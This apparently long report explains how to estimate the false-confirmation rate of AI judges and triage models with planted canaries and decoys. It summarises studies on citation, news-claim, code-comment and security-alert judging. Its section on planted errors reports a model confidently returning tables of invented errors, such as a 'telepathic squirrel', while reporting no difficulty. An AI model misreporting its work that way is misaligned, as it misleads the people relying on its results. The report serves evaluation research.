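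A perfect score can be misleading too. Suppose the maintainer had planted 20 canaries and the model had confirmed none. A model that confirms 14% of false findings would get this result about one time in twenty, since 0.86^20 is 0.049. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 14%, and at that rate the model would be expected to confirm 28 of 200 false candidates. The same problem occurs in proteomics. Gupta, Bandeira and colleagues (2011) observe in *Target-Decoy Approach and False Discovery Rate* that thousands of real matches often score above every decoy, which makes their estimated error rate 0% even though no identification method is perfect.

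The number of canaries required depends on how wide an interval the maintainer can accept. For a margin of *w* on either side of a rate *c*:

number of canaries ≈ 3.84 × *c* × (1 − *c*) ÷ *w*²

If the confirmation rate is around 15%, estimating it with a margin of error of 5 percentage points takes about 196 canaries, and a margin of 3 points takes about 544. Halving the margin takes four times as many canaries.

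She can also start from the precision she wants to demonstrate. To show with the decoy bound that at least 90% of 80 confirmed findings are true, she has to show that no more than about 8 of the 200 candidates are false confirmations, a rate of 4%. At 95% confidence, she needs 74 canaries if the model confirms none of them and 117 if it confirms one. Forty canaries are therefore too few to certify a very good model, though they are enough to expose a bad one.

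The samples of candidates, canaries and positive controls all contribute uncertainty to the corrected prevalence. Many published methods for calculating an interval for a Rogan–Gladen estimate omit some of this uncertainty. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* considers four methods. Three treat the sensitivity and specificity as known, and the fourth, by Rogan and Gladen, is known to perform poorly. Lee and colleagues recommend an interval that includes the uncertainty from all three samples. In the illustration, that interval runs from about 17% to 49%, or 35 to 99 true findings.

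In simulations with 1,000 answers to grade and 200 with known labels, their interval contained the true share about 95% of the time, whereas an interval around the raw share almost never did. They also had GPT-4.1-mini predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. The intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Given a fixed number of planted items, how should the maintainer divide them? Lee and colleagues derive a rule for this:

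canaries ÷ positive controls ≈ (1 ÷ share confirmed − 1) × √(false-confirmation rate ÷ (1 − sensitivity))

With the illustration's numbers the ratio is 1.84, so 60 planted items give the narrowest interval for prevalence when about 39 are canaries and 21 are positive controls, almost exactly the split she used. Precision depends so little on sensitivity that its interval is narrowest with about 56 canaries and 4 positive controls. But four positive controls would be too few to reveal that the model had started rejecting true findings, so the more even split is still better.

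A different calculation applies if the model returns a confidence score for each finding and the maintainer wants to choose a cut-off. *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (Mary and Roquain, 2021) studies this problem for any set of tests that comes with a sample of known-false items. The maintainer computes a p-value for each candidate by comparing its score with the canaries' scores. If no canary scores as high, the candidate gets the smallest possible p-value, which is 1/41 with 40 canaries. The maintainer then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the average share of false entries in a list. For a limit of 10% and 200 candidates, the procedure accepts the top *r* findings if their p-values are all at most 0.10 × *r*/200.

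If 60 true findings stand out clearly, the threshold is 0.03, and 33 canaries are enough to reach it. If only one stands out, the threshold is 0.0005, which takes 1,999 canaries. Mary and Roquain proved that this dependence on the number of clear findings is unavoidable in general, up to a constant factor. A maintainer looking for a single real vulnerability in a large batch therefore can't certify it by ranking it against a few dozen canaries.

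All these numbers assume that each canary gives independent information. Suppose the maintainer wrote 8 false claims and made 5 variants of each by changing the function names. A model that falls for one variant will probably fall for the others. Survey statisticians use a standard formula for such groups:

effective number = number of canaries ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within groups)

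If the correlation is 0.5, her 40 canaries give about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the interval around 15% widens to between 4% and 41%. If the variants always receive the same verdict, the 40 canaries give only as much information as 8. The same applies to asking the model about one canary five times. A similar problem arises in proteomics, where one peptide can produce many nearly identical spectra. He et al. proved that their corrected method works when each peptide counts once, but found it difficult to control the error rate when every spectrum counts separately.

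### What happens when canaries are easier to reject than real errors

Larger samples do nothing for a more serious problem. The model may confirm the batch's own false findings more often, or less often, than it confirms canaries. Here is how the illustration changes if the canary result stays at 6 of 40 but the rate on unplanted false findings is different:

| Rate on unplanted false findings | True findings confirmed | False findings confirmed | Precision |
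|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74 | 6 | 93% |
| 15% (same as the canaries) | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| 30% | 30 | 50 | 37.5% |
| 40% | 0 | 80 | 0% |

In the third row, the model is twice as likely to confirm an unplanted false finding as a canary. Precision is half the estimate and far below the decoy bound's supposed minimum of 62.5%. The maintainer sees the same counts in every row (80 of 200, 6 of 40 and 18 of 20). If she planted 4,000 canaries of the same kind, her interval would be very narrow but still centered on the wrong rate.

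This can easily happen, as a proteomics study shows. Danilova, Voronkova and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in False Discovery Rate Estimation in Mass-Spectrometry-Based Peptide Identification*, trained a neural network to tell the predicted spectra of real peptides from those of reversed ones. It scored 0.902 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then built a scoring formula that favoured real peptides over decoys, so the decoys no longer measured errors. The formula let them match all 69,705 spectra in a yeast dataset to real peptides. They described these matches as "possibly all garbage", but the estimated error rate was about 7%.

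Such a formula can arise by accident. In one of their experiments, an enzyme had cut proteins into peptides at particular points, so none of the real sequences contained an uncut point. Reversing a sequence to make a decoy sometimes created one. Percolator, a popular program, counts uncut points in its normal scoring, and it marked down the 5,226 decoy matches that had them. A maintainer could leave a similar trace in her canaries, for example by always citing short functions or never mentioning a compiler version.

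Decoys can also make the estimated error rate too high. Danilova and colleagues give an example of a peptide whose reversed sequence has exactly the same predicted spectrum, so the decoy scores as well as the right answer. A canary that differs from a true finding by one minor detail could have the same effect. If the model confirms it because it overlooked that detail, we learn little about how the model would handle an ordinary false report.

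Even realistic canaries can give a misleading confirmation rate because of how a model uses context. Gupta and colleagues describe an imaginary program that takes another program's results and, for every peptide listed, adds a spurious neighbour from the same protein. This doubles both the real matches and the decoy matches, so the estimated error rate stays the same even though the additions are spurious. A triage model might behave a little like this if confirming one overflow in a function made it more likely to believe the next report about that function. Real reports often cluster around weak code, so canaries scattered across sound code would miss this effect. This is a reason to place some canaries next to genuine bugs.

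The overall confirmation rate can also mislead when a batch mixes different kinds of error. Suppose that half of the 40 canaries cite invented functions and the other half draw a wrong conclusion from true facts, and that the model confirms 1 of the first 20 and 5 of the second 20. The overall rate is 15%, but the rates for the two kinds are 5% and 25%. If 90% of the false findings in the batch are wrong conclusions, the expected rate on them is 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 5% = 23%, and the estimated precision falls from 75% to 57%. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar calculation for judges that react to features such as the length of an answer. Estimating a separate rate for each kind requires more canaries, because each rate has its own sampling error. The maintainer also has to know roughly how common each kind is among the false findings in her batch.

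In their chatbot test, Lee and colleagues ensured exchangeability by drawing the labelled examples at random from the data they wanted to grade. Invented canaries don't have that guarantee. To get it, the maintainer has to check some unplanted findings by hand. In a random 20 of the 80 confirmed findings, she should find about 5 false ones if precision is 75%, but 12 or 13 if it is 37.5%. At half an hour each, the 20 checks take ten hours.

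Those 20 checks also estimate precision directly. If 5 of the findings are false, the 95% Wilson interval for precision runs from 53% to 89%. The interval from the 40 canaries was wider, 40% to 89%, and required assuming exchangeability. For a single batch, hand-checking is therefore the better measurement if the maintainer has time for it. Canaries make more sense when checking a real finding takes much longer than writing a false one, or when she needs a warning before anybody has worked through the confirmed list.

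### An audit that uses shuffled labels as decoys

In June 2026, *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) introduced JANUS, a tool for auditing language models that uses the decoy calculation. JANUS tests explanations of why a model makes mistakes. If an auditor considers enough explanations, some will fit the errors by chance, and JANUS uses decoys to estimate how many.

In their main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 160 questions about documents full of tables and got 102 right. The researchers had listed ten yes/no properties of the questions in advance, such as whether the answer required three table lookups instead of one. The audit then went as follows:

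1. They split the questions into two halves, one for finding patterns and one for checking them.
2. For each property, they subtracted the error rate on questions without it from the error rate on questions with it. Across all 160 questions, the error rate was 65% with the longer lookups and 7.5% without, a difference of 57.5 percentage points.
3. They made 200 decoys. For each one, they took a property and shuffled its yes and no labels among the questions in the first half. The number of yeses stayed the same, but any link between the label and the model's errors was now accidental.
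4. They looked for the smallest difference that a property would have to show so that the estimated false discovery proportion was at most 10%.
5. They kept a property only if it also showed a difference of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, in the second half.

The estimate in the fourth step is:

estimated false discovery proportion = (number of properties ÷ number of decoys) × decoys that pass ÷ properties that pass

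For instance, if 6 of the 10 properties and 12 of the 200 decoys passed, the decoy bound would be (10/200) × 12/6, or 10%. With the maintainer's numbers, the same formula gives (200/40) × 6/80, or 37.5%, so her confirmed list would fail a 10% limit. A list of 80 would pass only if the model had confirmed at most one canary, because two would give 12.5%.

JANUS kept six properties in this experiment, five of them related to long lookups, and none on samples from two public benchmarks. The 10% limit is not a guarantee. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that every pattern was false, JANUS reported at least one in 8.5% of 50,000 runs on one benchmark's data. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with the same check on the second half, did so in 1.4%. In a separate set of runs, increasing the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 reduced JANUS's rate from 8.4% to 3.7%, so having too few decoys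 was a large part of the problem, as it is with canaries.

The decoys in JANUS are nevertheless very different from canaries, because no model ever reads them. Haiku had already answered the questions, and the decoys were used only in arithmetic on its recorded errors, so it could not detect them or be misled by them. A computer can easily shuffle labels a thousand times, whereas somebody has to write each canary and prove it false. If many shuffled labels pass, the auditor learns that her sample is noisy enough to produce large differences by chance, while a maintainer who sees many canaries pass learns that the model tends to confirm false claims.

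## Experiments that give model judges fabricated claims

Six studies published between October 2025 and November 2026 show which false claims language models accept. None planted canaries in a triage batch, but each tested part of the idea. Their results conflict on the basic question of whether model judges tend to accept or reject claims.

### Judges that accept almost everything

In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models wrote comments to help high-school students fix mistakes in 366 Python programs from programming assignments. Each model then judged all the comments, including its own, as valid or invalid. Human experts had labelled the 5,973 comments from six of the models and found 453 (7.6%) invalid. Of these, 91 referred to code that was not in the student's program, much like a bug report about an invented function. The others gave incorrect advice.

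The judges were GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini from OpenAI; Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash from Google; Claude 3 Opus, 3.5 Sonnet and 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic; Qwen Coder Plus; and DeepSeek V2.5. Most accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected under 25% of the invalid ones. In triage terms, their sensitivity was above 96% and their false-confirmation rate was above 75%. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 judges, which limits the voting schemes the researchers tried next.

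Overall accuracy is misleading here, as it was in the SQLite example. A judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones is right about 91% of the time on this data, while a program that accepts every comment is right 92% of the time. If the same judge triaged the 200 SQLite reports with the same error rates, only about 18% of the findings it confirmed would be true.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, rejecting 53.5% of the invalid comments, more than any other judge, but it also accepted the smallest share of the valid ones, 83.8%. The signal detection formulas from the section on planting canaries suggest that it was stricter but no better at telling valid comments from invalid ones. Its *d*, which measures that ability, is 1.07, and a judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones has a *d* of 1.08.

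The invalid comments were actual mistakes made by models, so this experiment measures what canaries are supposed to estimate. However, it covers only one task, and the prompt may have encouraged agreement. The prompt attributed the comments to a teaching assistant and included a worked example in which a judge accepts a comment, although it also warned that some comments might be invalid. About 10% of the verdicts were unusable because the judge had not followed the required format. The models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and some later results do not show the same tendency to answer "yes".

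### A judge that errs in the other direction

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) studies whether training makes language models invent references. The twelve models in the main analysis produced 40,840 citations, too many to check by hand. A program therefore looked up each one in bibliographic databases, and a language model with web search judged those that the databases had not confirmed.

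Naboulsi decided beforehand to use the judge only if its verdicts matched hand-made labels on at least 90% of a sample. They matched on 48 of 50 citations, or 96%. But 44 of the 50 were real, so a program that always answered "real" would have scored 88%. The difference is four citations, which could be chance (p = 0.125). These figures imply that the judge recognised four of the six fabrications. Missing two of six is compatible with a true miss rate between about 10% and 70%.

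Six known-false items were too few to test the judge, so Naboulsi drew a second sample of 150 citations with a deliberately high share of fabrications. On this sample, the system clearly beat the program that always answers "real". It flagged 57 of the 73 citations that the hand labels marked as fabricated, a recall of 0.781, and missed the other 22%. The same reasoning justifies planting canaries, since when false items are rare, testers have to add more to measure the error rate on them.

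The judge's errors were mainly wrongful rejections, the opposite of agreeableness bias. Of the 60 citations it called fabricated, 12 were real. When it disagreed with the databases and called a citation real, it was right 43 times out of 45.

Many of the missed fabrications never reached the judge. The system accepted every citation that the databases confirmed, and 8 of the 20 confirmed citations in the sample were fabricated. By subtraction, these seem to account for half of the 16 misses. The same could happen in bug triage if a simple filter confirms some findings before they reach the model. Canaries sent straight to the model would not measure the filter's mistakes, so they should enter at the same point as real findings.

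The judge's behavior also changed during the work. It called 37% of the first 16,500 citations fabricated, 49% of the next 7,500 and 50% of the last 7,980, though the mix of citations hardly varied. It also skipped searches more often in the middle stretch. Its search rate later recovered, but its verdicts did not return to their earlier pattern, and Naboulsi could not establish why. Canaries planted only at the start of a long run would miss a shift like this, which is a reason to spread them throughout.

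All these figures rest on labels that Naboulsi assigned alone, so it is unknown how often a second person would have disagreed. The tendency towards rejection may also not hold for court cases, because the judge had no access to the case-law database. It settled almost half of the legal citations after a single search and called 90% of those real. Naboulsi suspects that it often confirmed that a case existed without checking the volume and page.

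### How the kind of fabrication changes the result

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) come closest to studying how to write canaries. In *HALLMARK*, they fabricated citations in 14 ways and measured which ones models caught. Their benchmark has 2,526 bibliography entries, of which 1,490 are false. To get the false entries, they altered real ones, had a language model invent others, wrote some by hand to defeat particular checks, and collected some from published papers.

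The main results come from 1,119 entries, 606 of them false. Each model saw one entry at a time and could not look anything up. These are six of the twelve models, leaving out entries on which a model answered "uncertain":

| Model | False citations it accepted | Genuine citations it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9% | 15% |
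| GPT-5.1 | 16% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 5% |

Canaries would measure the left-hand column, where DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 do equally well. The right-hand column, which requires positive controls, shows that DeepSeek-V3.2 also rejected most of the genuine citations. Some small models were more extreme. Qwen3-14B, for example, rejected 99% of the false citations and 98% of the genuine ones.

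Most of the models caught nearly all the crude fabrications, such as placeholder authors or a nonexistent conference. The hardest kinds for almost every model were real titles with another paper's authors and titles that differed from a real one by a word or two, such as "Attention Is All You Want" instead of "Attention Is All You Need". Wholly invented papers were easier because models tend to reject papers they do not recognise, though a person would have to search hard to rule them out. Since the models found fabrications close to the truth harder to catch, these results support making canaries by altering true findings.

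However, some of the near-miss titles are barely false. Kim and colleagues made some of them by removing a hyphen, dropping an article or switching between British and American spelling. A model that accepts "self supervised" for "self-supervised" is arguably right. Some of the apparent difficulty may therefore come from labels that mark such titles as false. A maintainer creates the same problem if her altered bug report still describes a real bug.

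Kim and colleagues also broke down the results for three models by the source of each false citation. GPT-5.1 accepted none of the 60 that they had written by hand to defeat checks, 15% of the 410 made by altering real entries, 34% of the 90 that a language model had invented, and 11% of the 46 that came from published papers. If those 46 were the batch's own errors, handwritten canaries would have given an estimated confirmation rate of zero, and model-written canaries would have overstated the rate threefold. These results are direct evidence that exchangeability can fail, but they measure the size of the failure only roughly, because the groups are small and contain different kinds of fabrication, and GPT-5.1 had written most of the model-invented entries.

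Rewording the prompt also shifted a model's rejection rate for genuine citations by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the ranking of the models stayed nearly the same. With the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 7% of genuine citations in May 2026 and 15% in September. The prompt may have made the models more likely to reject citations, since it listed all 14 kinds of fabrication.

Access to databases made models reject more citations, both false and genuine. When GPT-5.1 could make up to five lookups per citation, it accepted 3% of the false ones, down from 16%, but rejected 48% of the genuine ones, up from 41%. It tended to call a citation fabricated as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database lacks some real papers. Naboulsi's judge, which also searched for evidence, made the same kind of error.

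### Copies of a false claim

A triage batch may contain the same false finding several times. The fabricated SQLite advisories, for example, soon appeared in the records of organisations that had not reproduced them. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether such repetition persuades model judges. They invented people, made false claims about them (that somebody was born in Lima, say), and showed each claim to four judges with one or more short news reports in support. The outlets were invented too. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each judge accepted:

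| Judge | One report | 3 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 3 reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 55% | 44% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 78% | 50% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 86% | 85% | 100% |

Without any report, the judges accepted at most 1% of the claims. The two smaller models accepted claims far more often with three identical reports from different outlets than with one. The increases for the Gemini models could be chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance rate was already high with one report. Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Prompt length does not explain the drop for phi4, which still accepted 93% of the claims when the three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports.

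Acceptance also depended on who published the copies. When all three came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. A note explaining that the three copies were reprints of a single wire story did not significantly change either model's acceptance rate. With the same note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted nothing, but it also rejected true claims, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning.

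The judges could not have known whether these claims about invented people were true, and all accepted the true ones at nearly the same rates as the false ones. The experiment therefore measures credulity rather than the ability to spot errors. The best answer was "unsure". When Metales and colleagues allowed that answer, phi4 chose it for 68% of the claims with one report but only 4% with three copies. Judges resisted more when they had relevant knowledge. Three copies raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of false claims about well-known facts from 6% to only 16%.

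A maintainer can merge duplicate reports before triage, a remedy similar to one that Metales and colleagues tested. They inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real news articles and showed the judge only one report from each chain of copies. This reduced the share of copied lies that phi4 accepted from well over half to 9%. If her real batch contains many repeats, the maintainer can also plant some canaries two or three times in different words, because canaries that appear only once would not show how the model responds to repetition.

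### Judges that compare exact duplicates

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave a judge two identical answers to a question and asked which was better. The right response is a tie, so any preference is an error. They call such errors dark current, after the faint signal that a light sensor produces in total darkness. The pairs work much like canaries, but using them doesn't require proving that a fabricated claim is false.

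In the main experiment, two Qwen models judged 102 duplicate pairs, each with a neutral and a strict prompt. Neither model invented a preference with either prompt, so the true rate is probably below 3%. As positive controls, the models also judged 102 pairs in which one answer was better according to a public benchmark. They picked the better answer 82% and 87% of the time with the neutral prompt, and 59% and 79% of the time with the strict one. The strict-prompt results did not meet the researchers' standard for usefulness. The duplicates alone did not reveal this difference between prompts. In another test, gpt-oss-120b met the standard with the neutral prompt but invented a preference in 2 of 102 duplicate pairs.

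Exact duplicates are probably too easy a test. In a smaller, exploratory experiment, three older models declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical text. But when two differently worded answers met the same list of requirements, Llama 3.1 8B chose a winner every time, Qwen2.5-14B almost every time, and Qwen2.5-32B 26% of the time. Usami and colleagues did not verify that these answers were equally good, so some preferences may have been justified. Llama's mostly were not, because for 58 of 60 pairs it chose the same position, first or second, after the answers had swapped places. A strict prompt cut Qwen2.5-32B's rate from 26% to zero, but it also reduced the model's success at recognising a slightly better answer from 94% to 50%. A maintainer who rewrites her prompt until no canary gets through may likewise make the model worse at recognising real findings.

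Llama also chose a winner in all 80 pairs in which both answers were blank. Pooling those pairs with the 40 text pairs would give it an invented-preference rate of 67%, which is far from its rate on either kind alone.

### Planted errors in 60 papers

All the experiments so far gave models claims or answers to judge. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted errors in documents and asked a model to find them. They took 150 published papers on supply chains and medicine and put three errors in each:

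- a misspelling, such as "efficency";
- a reversed claim, such as "deteriorations" in place of "improvements";
- an absurd phrase, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain".

They then asked the free version of Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers, chosen at random, under three workloads:

| Workload | Papers | Planted errors | Errors found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
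| One paper at a time | 2 | 6 | 3 (50%) | 19–81% |
| Small batches, of 7 and 3 papers | 10 | 30 | 18 (60%) | 42–75% |
| Six batches of 8 papers | 48 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) | 1–7% |

The results for single papers and small batches are too imprecise to tell apart. The drop in the last row is far too large to be due to chance. Four of the six batches in that row yielded no planted errors, and no batch yielded more than 2 of its 24.

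The model reported no difficulty and returned complete tables of made-up errors in the requested format, with page numbers, the supposed original wording and its reasoning. The errors included "telepathic squirrel", "quantum-powered toaster" and "flying pancake", which imitate the planted absurdities but appear in none of the papers. In one paper with the planted phrase "volcano dance", the model reported "disco dance".

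The planted errors work like positive controls. They measure how many real errors the model detects, but not whether it would reject a false report of one, so they are not canaries. The invented errors are the part of this study most relevant to canaries, because a second model might have to triage false findings of this kind. They could also serve as canaries, but only easy ones, since a text search proves them false.

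The experiment cannot establish that large batches make models fabricate. Parekh and colleagues supplied every paper as a web link, so a larger batch also meant more documents to retrieve. The model may have failed to open them and written what it expected to find. The researchers call this the main weakness of their design and suggest repeating the test with the text placed directly in the prompt.

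The batch sizes are another reason for doubt. The last six batches had 8 papers each, only one more than the supply-chain batch, in which the model found 15 of 21 errors. One extra paper is unlikely to explain a fall from 71% to 3%. The total workload might explain it if all six batches were in the same conversation, but Parekh and colleagues do not report whether they were. They also scored only one run of each workload.

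In the two smaller workloads, the model found 9 of 12 absurd phrases but only 6 of 12 misspellings and 6 of 12 reversed claims. "Dolphin choir" made up 37 of the 60 absurd phrases across the whole test, so a model that noticed it once could have looked for it again. In the smaller workloads, the model found "dolphin choir" 6 of 8 times and the other absurd phrases 3 of 4 times. The repetition did not visibly raise the score, but these samples are too small to rule out an effect.

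In one supply-chain paper, the model missed all three planted errors and reported six others. Nobody checked whether the six were mistakes in the original paper. They may have been, because in earlier research that Parekh and colleagues cite, reviewers found that most of the unplanted errors models flagged were genuine.

### Where the results agree and clash

Three of these experiments tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. It accepted 47% of the invalid programming comments, 52% of the fabricated citations and 64% of the lies supported by a single news report. Although these rates are similar, its acceptance rate in the news experiment ranged from 0% to 100% depending on how the reports were presented. A false-confirmation rate is specific to the combination of model, task, prompt and kind of false claim.

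The results differ most in the direction of the errors. Jain and colleagues' judges accepted too much and Naboulsi's rejected too much, while the models in HALLMARK did one or the other. The direction plausibly depends on what a judge does when it finds nothing. The judges of programming comments were given all the relevant code and had to find a flaw by reasoning, so they accepted the comment if they missed the flaw. The citation judges looked for a record that the cited work existed, so a failed search counted against it. False accusations rose when models gained access to databases, which fits this explanation, but differences in the models and prompts could also have contributed.

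If the explanation is right, the same triage model could confirm a bug report with faulty reasoning and reject a genuine one because it could not find the function the report names. Canaries with wrong conclusions would expose the first error, and positive controls that are hard to look up would expose the second.

The two citation studies also define a false claim differently. Naboulsi told the judge to accept a real paper with the wrong venue or a mistyped title, whereas Kim and colleagues count both as fabrications. Accepting such a citation would be correct in the first study and an error in the second, so the two studies' rates are not directly comparable.

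The experiments don't establish whether a model confirms more canaries when it has 200 findings to triage than when it has 10. The citation judges saw one citation at a time, the news judges one claim, and the duplicate judges one pair. Only Parekh and colleagues varied the workload, but their model was searching for errors rather than judging claims.

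## Tests on security findings known to be false

Security researchers have run larger tests of this kind, using alerts and code whose correct verdicts they already know. These tests are closer to the maintainer's job than tests that use citations or news reports. Most of them measure false rejections, in which the model rejects a true finding, as well as false confirmations.

### How someone triages a security finding

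Many of the findings come from scanners, programs that search source code for dangerous patterns without running it. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, describe a typical false alarm. A small Java web program stores a visitor's text in a table under the name keyB and a harmless fixed value under keyA. It then reads keyA and puts the result into an operating-system command. Two scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, warn that a visitor could run commands on the server. A person would triage this alert in four steps:

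1. Read the alert to see exactly what it claims, here that a visitor's text ends up in a command.
2. Open the cited code and find the line that runs the command.
3. Work backwards to check whether an attacker can reach the flaw. The command uses the value from keyA, which no visitor can change.
4. Give a verdict, in this case "false alarm".

The scanners detected visitor data entering the table and a value being read from it, but didn't track which entry the value came from. Real alerts can take much longer to label. One of the researchers spent about 20 hours on 48 alerts from real Java projects, or about 25 minutes each.

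Rejecting a finding is harder to justify than confirming one, because a single input that triggers the flaw proves the finding true, while a rejection implies that no such input exists. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) therefore introduces EVIDENT, a system in which a language model only prepares the code for analysis. EVIDENT drops a warning only if a conventional analyser rules out the error, and unresolved warnings stay on the list.

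### Safe code that looks dangerous

Amazon Web Services (AWS) built Deception Benchmark to test whether models can recognise safe code that looks risky. AWS's *The state of AI for security* describes 14,822 samples in 16 languages, about half of them vulnerable. In one safe sample, a web page passes a visitor's input to a database, which looks exploitable, but the query treats the input only as data. In other samples, the code has a real weakness, but a network rule supplied with it blocks the attack. Models did even worse on these, often ignoring the rule.

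Twelve models judged each sample in a single pass, without tools. They used either a direct prompt or a stricter one called "proof-of-exploit":

| Model | Safe code flagged, direct | Vulnerable code missed, direct | Safe code flagged, strict | Vulnerable code missed, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 5% | 25% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 2% | 32% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 2% | 10% | 34% |
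| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 1% | 10% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86% | 1% | 32% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 1% | 64% | 12% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 89% | 1% | 45% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 0% | 43% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 0% | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 1% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 0% | 33% | 16% |
| Mistral Large | 99% | 0% | 49% | 21% |

With the direct prompt, most models missed very few vulnerabilities because they flagged almost everything. The stricter prompt led to fewer false alarms but more missed vulnerabilities. AWS considers rates of 10% or lower for both errors the minimum standard for production use, and no combination of model and prompt met it.

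The signal detection formulas from the section on planting canaries can show whether the stricter prompt made a model better at telling vulnerable code from safe code, measured by *d*, or only less likely to confirm findings. Claude Opus 5's *d* was 1.84 with the direct prompt and 1.64 with the strict one, so it became stricter but no better at telling the two apart. GPT-5.4's *d* rose from 1.29 to 1.70, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.93 to 0.52.

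These error rates are probably higher than the same models would show on ordinary code, because AWS discarded any sample that models easily got right, or made it harder. The task also differs from triage, in which a model receives a specific claim that it can try to refute. These models had to decide whether code was vulnerable at all.

Accuracy can be much higher with easier cases and a better set-up. In *VulnSAGE* (2026), GPT-5.5 was given the parts of a program that bear on a scanner's report, and judged 97 of 100 reports correctly. The same model was right on only 57% to 63% of the cases in Deception Benchmark. The 100 reports came from Juliet, a public collection of artificial test programs, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the set-up.

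Half of the cases in both tests were vulnerable, which is unusual for scanner output. *SASTBENCH* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) used a more realistic mix of 299 known vulnerabilities and 2,438 scanner findings presumed to be false. The best configuration, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a detailed security prompt, confirmed about 35% of the presumed false findings and rejected 42% of the real vulnerabilities, for a precision of 17%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same prompt confirmed about 55% and rejected 28%, for a precision of 14%. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest accuracy, 68%, although it confirmed a slightly larger share of the presumed false findings than of the real vulnerabilities.

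Feiglin and Dar presumed a scanner finding was false if it lay outside any function with a known vulnerability and described a different type of weakness. Some of these findings may be real bugs that nobody has reported, so the models may be better than they appear.

### Agents that filter scanner alerts

Xiong and Zhang tested whether models do better as agents, which can open files and search a project before giving a verdict. They combined Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek Chat with the agent programs Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent.

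The first tests used the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of 2,740 small Java programs. Four scanners together raised alarms on 1,303 of its 1,325 safe programs. Claude Sonnet 4 confirmed 23.0% of these false alarms when it worked from a single prompt, but only 6.3% with SWE-agent. GPT-5's rate fell less, from 20.4% to 14.1%, and DeepSeek Chat's rose slightly, from 11.2% to 13.1%.

The setup that reached 6.3%, Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent, also rejected 314 of 1,411 real flaws, or 22%, in the vulnerable programs. It rejected about 1% of the flaws that let attackers tamper with database queries, but 77% of those involving weak encryption and 85% of those involving weak hashing. Positive controls drawn only from database flaws would not have revealed this problem.

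The researchers also sampled 50 CodeQL alerts from real Java projects, of which 31 were false and 19 were true. A few runs did not finish, so some of these rates rest on slightly fewer alerts:

| Model and set-up | False alerts confirmed | True alerts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, single prompt | 39% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands | 32% | 11% |
| DeepSeek Chat, single prompt | 32% | 58% |
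| DeepSeek Chat, OpenHands | 61% | 0% |
| GPT-5, single prompt | 14% | 57% |
| GPT-5, OpenHands | 7% | 67% |

GPT-5 with OpenHands removed 93% of the false alerts, the most of any combination, but also rejected 12 of 18 true ones. If the maintainer looked only at canaries, she would choose this combination. DeepSeek Chat with OpenHands kept every true alert but confirmed most of the false ones.

On 50 newer alerts from C and C++ projects, Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent confirmed 1 of 22 false alerts and rejected 1 of 28 true ones. On the Java alerts, it had confirmed 36% of the false ones and rejected 26% of the true ones. Without the agent, Claude confirmed 14 of the 22 false C and C++ alerts from a single prompt, and it did no better when it received every file the agent had opened. Xiong and Zhang conclude that searching step by step helped more than having extra text.

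Agents sometimes confirmed a false alert because they had found a different problem. In the failures involving weak encryption, the program also showed visitors its internal error messages, and the agents treated this as evidence that the alert was right. A model could confirm a canary for the same reason if the maintainer places it beside a genuine bug. She should decide in advance whether to count such a confirmation, and read the model's reasons before scoring its answer.

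### Repeating the verdict

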